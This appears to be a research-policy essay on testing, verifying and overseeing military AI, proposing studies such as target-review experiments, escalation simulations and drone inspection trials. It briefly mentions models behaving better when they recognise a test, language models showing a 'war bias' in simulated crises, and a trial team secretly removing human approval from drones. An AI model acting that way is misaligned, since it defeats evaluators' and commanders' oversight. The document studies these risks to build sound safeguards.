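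Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it contributes to their missions. A model that invents facts without users noticing could still be widely used. Measuring its contribution to missions might reveal the problem, if the Department counts errors as well as successes.

The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. A serious argument for this approach is that soldiers in the field may find faults that a slow formal trial would miss. It works best when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, as when a program drafts a supply request. It works badly for targeting, because a strike can destroy the evidence that it was a mistake.

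The cuts to the test office came earlier, in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said the office performed redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* said the cut could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight.

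A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results. Critics in both houses of Congress cited its figures in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes under oversight | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 2.1 | 5.8 |

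The number of authorised posts differs from the number of staff because some posts were vacant. The last row is calculated by division, and it understates the change because the office also lost its contractors from a research institute that managed its test data. Staff had no access to that central data for about two months. Some told GAO that they now oversee programmes in fields they do not know well.

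The staff cuts do not explain the whole reduction in oversight, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) attributes the shorter list to several factors. GAO also asks whether Congress needs to require oversight of programmes on a faster acquisition route. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes, so it might never review a targeting program bought this way. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach soldiers with undocumented faults, but neither its report nor the critics' letter identifies an AI system that did.

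### China, NATO and the Netherlands

Chinese military writers have many of the same doubts. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Sam Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. The articles raised concerns about poor data, weak testing, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust. This is good evidence that Chinese specialists know about AI's limits. It does not show whether the army has rejected or restricted anything as a result, because China publishes very little about its tests and purchasing decisions.

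In 2021 NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and the ability to switch a system off. In its revised strategy of 2024, it called for shared testing across the alliance. In March 2025 it bought a version of Maven. In its announcement, NATO stressed that the purchase had taken only six months from setting the requirement, but gave no error rates. NATO may have tested the system thoroughly in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether its principles affected the purchase.

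In one small case, a known risk changed a decision by the Dutch defence ministry. Afina and Mannsperger report that tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel had begun using public language models that were not designed for sensitive information. The ministry responded by developing a similar tool with no internet connection. This made using language models safer by addressing leaks, though not wrong answers, and did not necessarily reduce their use.

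### The increased-use objection

The Dutch response leads to the main objection to the whole idea, that armies use a system more when it becomes safer. Suppose a targeting aid fails in 10% of uses and an army uses it 100 times a month. Researchers cut the failure rate to 2%, and the army becomes confident enough to use it 1,000 times a month. Failures then rise from 10 a month to 20.

| | Failure rate | Uses | Failures |
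|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| After | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

Each use is five times safer, yet total failures double. Any increase in use of more than fivefold would have cancelled the gain.

Some evidence supports the assumption behind this. Lushenko's officers trusted precise systems more, and the cadets followed advisers nearly twice as often when the advisers were labelled "extensively tested". Locks on nuclear weapons also did not lead NATO governments to keep fewer of them. The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at about 7,300 in 1971, nine years after Kennedy ordered the locks. The stockpile grew mostly because NATO feared a Soviet invasion, but the locks made a large, dispersed stockpile easier to defend politically.

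The usual reply is that the extra uses may replace something worse. Suppose people previously did some of the extra 900 tasks and made mistakes in 5% of them. If they did all 900, they made 45 mistakes in addition to the machine's 10, so the total falls from 55 to 20. If the 900 are new attacks that the army would not otherwise have made, the total rises from 10 to 20. The total stays the same if 200 of the 900 uses replace human work.

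Making a rocket interceptor more reliable means fewer failures, because the number of incoming rockets largely determines how often a crew fires it. But an army can nearly always find more things to attack, so making target-proposing software more reliable could lead the army to use it more, offsetting the lower failure rate. A limit on use would help. At a failure rate of 2%, an army that stopped at 500 uses a month would have no more failures than before.

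Counting failures also leaves out harm from systems that work, such as guidance so good that it makes a government more willing to attack its neighbour. Reliability research does not address this kind of harm, and only limits on what armies do with the system can help.

### Revealing limits, removing them and letting outsiders check

Research that exposes a system's failure rate, rather than lowering it, can reduce the number of failures without improving the system. Suppose a supplier claims a failure rate of 2%, the army uses the system 1,000 times a month, and the true rate is 10%. The army then has 100 failures a month. If an independent test reveals the true rate and the army goes back to using the system 100 times a month, failures fall to 10 a month.

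Research that reveals an AI system's limits is therefore the most likely to make an army want less AI or use it more narrowly. Research that removes those limits, such as retraining the missile finder on images from other angles, is more likely to lead the army to use AI more widely. Researchers cannot entirely separate the two, because developers can use a published fault to improve the system and enemies can exploit it. But researchers can choose which kind of work to do first, and whether to state the conditions in which a repaired system still fails.

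Armies that want to use AI have a reason to prefer funding research that fixes its flaws. Even people who argue for studying its limits often present safety as a way to get AI adopted. In a 2019 report for the US Navy, the research organisation CNA recommended "appropriate trust", which means neither trusting AI too much nor refusing to use it. This is sensible advice for a navy that has already decided to use AI, but it leaves little room to conclude that a particular system should not be deployed.

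Research that lets outsiders check claims affects the belief and requirement steps. It includes test sets that the supplier has never seen, records that nobody can alter undetected, and methods that let an inspector score a model without copying it. These tools help most when buyer and seller both want favorable results. A parliament could use them to challenge a ministry, or a ministry could use them to challenge a contractor. They can also increase the use of military AI, since a system that passes an independent test deserves more confidence than one supported only by its maker's claims.

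Outside checks also depend on published results. Journalists and researchers had long been able to read about faults in major weapons in the test office's annual reports. By 31 July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified reports from the test office's website.

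## What a security-focused research agenda would need

Several groups have published agendas for military AI or for AI safety since 2025. The military AI agendas are mostly recommendations to governments. The most detailed research plan comes from civilian AI safety and leaves out much of the military problem.

### Five agendas compared

The ten-step road map by Persi Paoli and colleagues is a set of policies. The first step is a UN process to agree on principles and confidence-building measures, and the next two are for regional organisations. The other seven are for governments, which should write a national strategy, set up review boards, keep logs, improve their data, test systems throughout their life cycles, train staff and revise operating procedures. The road map sets no standard that systems must meet in testing. Its closest proposal to research is a mechanism for states to report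 AI accidents and near-misses and learn from them together.

Afina and Mannsperger end their account of UNIDIR's 2025 conference with questions for the next one, UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), held on 18 and 19 June. They ask how reliable a system must be where failure has serious consequences, how buyers can turn validation into consistent purchasing standards, and when systems that passed testing individually become risky in combination. These are good research questions, but Afina and Mannsperger don't propose methods for answering them, and none of the questions covers how two enemies' systems would interact.

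The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) makes five core recommendations: build law and ethics into systems from the start, keep decisions on nuclear use under human control, adopt national policies that require rigorous testing, hold a permanent international dialogue, and create an expert network. These recommendations, too, concern policies and institutions. The expert network would maintain repositories and watch for new developments, which is useful but would produce little new evidence. The nuclear recommendation calls for a "legally binding" agreement but also accepts national policy declarations, which do not normally bind a government as a treaty does.

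Fujimoto and Benz propose developing tools to verify what military AI can do, studying how adversaries could cooperate (for example, through simulated negotiations), and finding ways to detect when people keep formal authority over a military system but lose real influence over it. They say little about how researchers would get access to military systems or how officers behave when using them.

The Singapore Consensus is the most detailed on technical work. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work when a model recognises them, secure facilities for outside evaluators, and hardware that would let "companies or even state actors" prove they are keeping commitments. Much of this would help an army that uses a language model in its headquarters. But the document leaves out narrow systems, and none of its seven policy areas, which range from cyber misuse to child safety, is military.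 The two communities share some people, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who served on both the Singapore steering committee and the Global Commission.

### A pass mark for one use

A reliability threshold means little without a stated use. Suppose an army wants software to propose vehicles as targets in open country, with an officer reviewing each proposal. The responsible minister decides that, on average, no more than one wrong target a month may get past the review. If the software makes 600 proposals a month and officers catch 60% of its errors, its error rate e has to satisfy

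600 × e × (1 − 0.6) ≤ 1

so at most about 1 proposal in 240 may be wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need about 720 independent proposals without an error. If officers catch only 30% of errors, the limit tightens to 1 in 420 and the test grows to 1,260 proposals.

The test needs old cases with known answers that the developers have not used for training, including some with decoys. Analysts should work through the same cases for comparison. If the software falls short of the required standard, the army can reject it or confine it to terrain where it passes. Writing the standard into the contract would also answer part of the conference's question about purchasing. Cases with known answers are probably easier than average, so the true error rate may be higher than the measured one.

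### Two hostile systems in one simulation

In a crisis between two armies' automated systems, each army can measure only its own side. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers are still studying how multiple agents behave when they interact, even in civilian settings.

An army could connect a working copy of its AI system to a simulated border and test it against stand-ins for the enemy, such as another copy of the system, agents built on open models, and rules written by specialists in the enemy's doctrine. Testing five settings of the system against eight opponents, with 200 runs for each pairing, would take 8,000 runs. Each run would start with a small disturbance, such as a drone crossing the border, and researchers would record whether activity had returned to normal after 20 exchanges.

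The researchers would need the system's real reaction times but no live weapons. If activity keeps growing against any plausible opponent, the army should add a delay or have a person approve moves that the rival can see. It should then repeat the runs to find out how long the delay must be. A good result covers only the opponents that the researchers thought to test. Two allied armies could check how realistic their stand-in opponents are by bringing their actual systems to a neutral laboratory and comparing the results.

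### Serving officers under time pressure

An experiment could test serving officers, instead of civilians and cadets, and measure how many wrong proposals they catch when they have six minutes or 72 seconds for each.

Sixty officers could work at both speeds on separate days, in random order, with software they might really use. If the organisers plant five wrong proposals in each session, the officers face 300 errors in total at each speed, comfortably enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 30%. Some sessions should contain fewer errors, because people may check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. The organisers should also remove a few real threats from the software's list to see whether the officers notice.

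The experiment should count how often officers accept good advice and reject bad advice, because trust alone would be a poor outcome measure. Afina and Mannsperger describe a conflict-forecasting system that users did not trust even though its predictions were accurate. Its developers concluded that the users were right to hold back, since users could not see how the system worked or when it would fail.

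An army would have to provide the officers' time and a copy of the software, and promise that individual scores will not reach promotion boards. If the catch rate at 72 seconds falls below the rate assumed in the pass mark, the army has a reason to limit how many proposals one officer reviews in a day.

### Inspectors against cheats

Researchers can test verification tools without waiting for a treaty. One team would operate a small fleet of drones and secretly break an agreed rule in 50 of 100 trials, for instance by removing the need for human approval. A second team would inspect the fleet, and a third would try to defeat the drones using what the inspectors learned. The teams could use old or purpose-built drones, so no army would have to expose a current weapon.

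Suppose the inspectors catch 45 of the 50 violations and wrongly accuse the fleet in 2 of the 50 honest trials. At those rates, if only 1 real inspection in 20 involved cheating, 54% of accusations would be true, so negotiators would need a further check before anyone made an accusation in public. If the third team defeated the drones much more easily after each inspection, armies would have good reason to refuse the method.

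Fujimoto and Benz suggest testing whether the computing power behind a military system predicts its dangers better than it does for AI in general. If so, states could agree on computing limits for military AI alone. The idea looks weak for small targeting models and more plausible for large models that plan operations. A clear negative result would still be useful, because governments could avoid building an inspection system around chips when chips are a poor indicator of danger.

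### A shared record of failures

UNIDIR's road map and the Singapore Consensus both include incident reporting. It is meant to find failures that recur across armies but that no single army would recognise as a pattern. Each report would state the type of system, its task, the software version, the conditions, what the people involved did, and the harm. Near-misses matter most because they are more common than incidents that cause harm. Armies would also have to report how often they use each system, since 20 failures in 1,000 uses and 20 in 100,000 call for different decisions.

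Civil aviation offers a model for confidential reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports from American pilots and controllers on behalf of the aviation regulator, which generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Soldiers would need similar protection, and an organization that does not command them would need to collect their reports.

A full report of a failure would show an enemy where to attack, so armies could withhold the details and share only broad categories, perhaps a year late. Allies would probably have to start the sharing. If three armies reported the same failure after a software update, all users could go back to the old version and require new tests. Investigators may also need the records of systems no longer in service. Afina and Mannsperger find that retirement gets less attention than any other stage of a system's life, although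 a retired system's logs may be evidence about past attacks.

### A worked study: does advice from AI lead to more attacks?

GC REAIM treats it as "established" that autonomous weapons have a "war bias" unless they come with strong oversight and transparent design. Its source is a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played the role of governments. The experiment did not test autonomous weapons or include a comparison group of human players. Armies would learn more from a study in which people make the decisions and a model advises them, because armies are most likely to use models that way.

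The participants would be serving officers and officials from several countries, in teams of three: a commander, an intelligence officer and a diplomat. Half the teams, chosen by lottery, would have a language model as their adviser, and the other half would have an experienced staff officer. Both advisers would get the same documents and the same amount of time, and would answer in typed messages. Without the human adviser for comparison, researchers could not tell the effect of the model from the effect of having any adviser.

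Each team plays four crises between fictional states, in random order:

- An uncrewed boat rams a frigate, and its owner blames jamming.
- An early-warning satellite reports a missile launch that radar does not confirm.
- A neighbour's annual exercise is much larger than announced.
- An AI agent from the rival's territory shuts down part of the power grid.

All four crises begin with an accident or a misunderstanding, though the players do not know this. Deadlines sharply changed one model's behaviour in Payne's games, so the rival issues an ultimatum in two of the crises, chosen at random for each team. Each crisis lasts up to eight turns of eight minutes. The rival follows fixed rules and never attacks first. Players can wait, negotiate or concede on every turn, and nobody wins or loses on points.

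The main outcome is whether the team orders an attack on the rival's forces or territory. The researchers commit to this measure before they begin, so they cannot later pick another because it gives a striking result. They also record concessions and whether the adviser proposed any. A model that always advised waiting would look perfect in these four crises, so each team also plays a fifth in which the rival is preparing to attack. The researchers report the results of the fifth crisis separately.

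The number of teams depends on how small a difference the study has to detect. If teams with a human adviser attack in a share p₁ of games and teams with a model in a share p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent games. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. For an increase from 20% to 40%, n is 79.

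A team's four games are not independent, because a cautious commander will tend to be cautious in all of them. If the correlation between a team's games is 0.3, four games provide as much information as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 2.1 independent ones. Each group then needs 38 teams.

| Attack rate, human adviser | Attack rate, model | Independent games per group | Teams per group | People in total |
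|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 36 | 18 | 108 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 38 | 228 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 | 139 | 834 |

The middle row is realistic, because Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 experts for their wargame. Both the 20% and the 0.3 are assumptions that a pilot would have to check. If the correlation were 0.6, the same study would need 336 people.

If the model raised the attack rate by 20 percentage points, an army should let it summarise reports but bar it from recommending actions in a crisis. If both groups attacked in 20% of games, the army could not treat the model as proven safe, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 12 percentage points fewer attacks to 12 points more.

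People may take more risks because it is only a game, but this affects both groups, so it distorts the difference between them less than it distorts each group's attack rate. Because the model may be obsolete before the results appear, researchers should also have each model play the crises alone several hundred times. A few such studies could show whether a model's own play predicts its effect on people. If it does, armies could screen new models in an afternoon.

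### Access and publication

Most of these studies need resources that only an army has. Afina and Mannsperger report that classification often keeps investigators from the documents and source code they need, and that a large model's logs can be too long to review without another AI. Outside evaluators would need security clearances and the right to choose their own test cases. They would also need to report to someone other than the programme's manager, such as a parliamentary committee.

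They would also need testing skills, which are scarce. David Sully of Advai, which sells AI testing, told the UNIDIR conference that courses teach engineers to build AI systems but rarely to make them fail, so armies often cannot check suppliers' claims. The shortage would also explain why so few public accounts of military AI include an error rate.

Publication rules should be in place before anyone knows the results. Suppose an army tests a useless safeguard 20 times, and each test has a 5% chance of making it appear to work. The chance of at least one apparent success is 64%, and if the army publishes only that test, readers will think the safeguard works. A public register could list every test before it begins, with its question and sample size. Afterwards the evaluators would publish the method and whether the system passed, but withhold test images and specific weaknesses. The army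 could have 60 days to object to a passage, and an independent reviewer would settle disputes. An enemy would learn something even from a bare "failed", so for systems in combat the result might have to go to the parliamentary committee first.

### Who pays and who takes part

There is little public money for this work, and it is hard to trace. UNIDIR named AI agents, links with cyber security and biosecurity, and the spread of AI technology as early research subjects for its new centre, but the launch announcement gave no budget. Civilian AI safety has had far more. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Travel and accommodation for the escalation study's 228 participants would cost $342,000 at an assumed $1,500 each, less than 3% of UNIDIR's income in 2025. Engineers, secure computers and staff with security clearances would cost more,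 but the published agendas give little basis for estimating how much.

Funders and future users can influence an agenda without controlling it. The defence ministries of Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented on the work of GC REAIM, whose commissioners take sole responsibility for the result. Such comments probably make recommendations more practical, but may also discourage ones that armies would dislike. A pooled fund would be safer than a single sponsor for the studies proposed here. Several governments would pay in for five years, scientists would choose the projects, and no donor could withdraw its share because of a finding.

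Countries without an AI industry have mostly taken part through consultations. Afina attended five regional consultations in 2025, and the Global Commission also met in five regions. These countries have a say in the wording of principles through consultations, but they could also contribute to the research. A recogniser tested only in temperate Europe needs images from deserts and tropical forests. The escalation study needs officers from countries that might be caught between two larger powers, and the incident record needs reports from places where imported weapons are in use.

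In return, these countries should get the results and a share of the testing capacity. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that regional organisations could run joint AI development projects. A joint test laboratory might be more useful to governments that buy their systems abroad. Ten countries paying $300,000 each a year would have $3 million a year to check suppliers' claims, a sum few of them could afford alone.

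### Safety engineering or frontier research?

People who agree that more research is needed still disagree about which kind. Khlaaf and West's argument for established safety engineering implies that research on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, distracts from untested products that armies already use. The pass-mark study follows their approach almost exactly, since it starts from a stated use and an accepted risk.

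Researchers on frontier models can argue that the old methods don't suit some failures, such as a model behaving better because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues also report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which makes the oversight hard to check. An army that buys agents from these developers faces both problems.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The Singapore Consensus organises its research on building systems around the steps of classic safety engineering: specify what the system should do, design it, and verify that it meets the specification. The choice is mainly about where to spend money, and it should depend on what armies are buying. For target recognition and drone guidance, the older methods need better data more than new theory. Frontier research is essential for agents that plan operations or defend networks.

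### Prohibit rather than study

Others would prohibit some uses now. An earlier paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, as Fujimoto and Benz summarise it, calls for a ban on using autonomous weapons without human involvement. Supporters of a ban can argue that research makes such weapons respectable and helps engineers improve them. GC REAIM also records the view that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines is an affront to human dignity, an objection that would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

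Before a study starts, its sponsors could ask which results would change their decision. If no result would persuade a government to let software launch nuclear weapons, the government can ban such launches without an experiment. If it would accept software that proposes targets at an error rate of one in 240 but not one in 20, it needs an experiment to measure the rate. A ban also requires research, because states have to define what they are banning and find a way to detect violations.

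Fujimoto and Benz list the arguments of sceptics who think any agreement is a mistake: openness reveals weaknesses to an enemy, successful arms control can make war more likely by disturbing the balance of power, and no treaty removes the conflict of interests behind an arms race. The treaty banning biological weapons also gives reason for caution. After decades of negotiation, it still has no formal verification system, partly because so many companies and laboratories do similar work for peaceful purposes.

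These arguments weaken the case for the verification study more than for the other studies. An army can use a pass mark, or learn how fast its officers can review targets, without an agreement with anyone, so a funder who can afford only two studies should probably choose the ones on those two subjects. The escalation study is nearly as useful without an agreement, since a government has its own reasons to know whether an adviser makes its commanders more likely to attack by mistake.

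### Should the work stay inside governments?

Defence ministries can argue that outsiders should be excluded from this research. Governments own the data, employ the officers and know the enemy's methods, and publishing a weakness could get soldiers killed. This argument is strong when the research concerns the details of a system in combat.

Officials who test their own army's weapons may come under pressure to approve them, and secrecy can hide flaws in the tests as well as in the weapons. A rival will also put little trust in a safety claim that nobody outside the army has examined. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role and point to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms.

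The work can be divided by what it would reveal. Governments would test fielded weapons in their own facilities, with cleared outsiders present. Universities and institutes could run the escalation study and the inspection trials openly, because these need only fictional states, commercial models and old drones. An army could run the officer experiment in private and publish the catch rates without naming the software.
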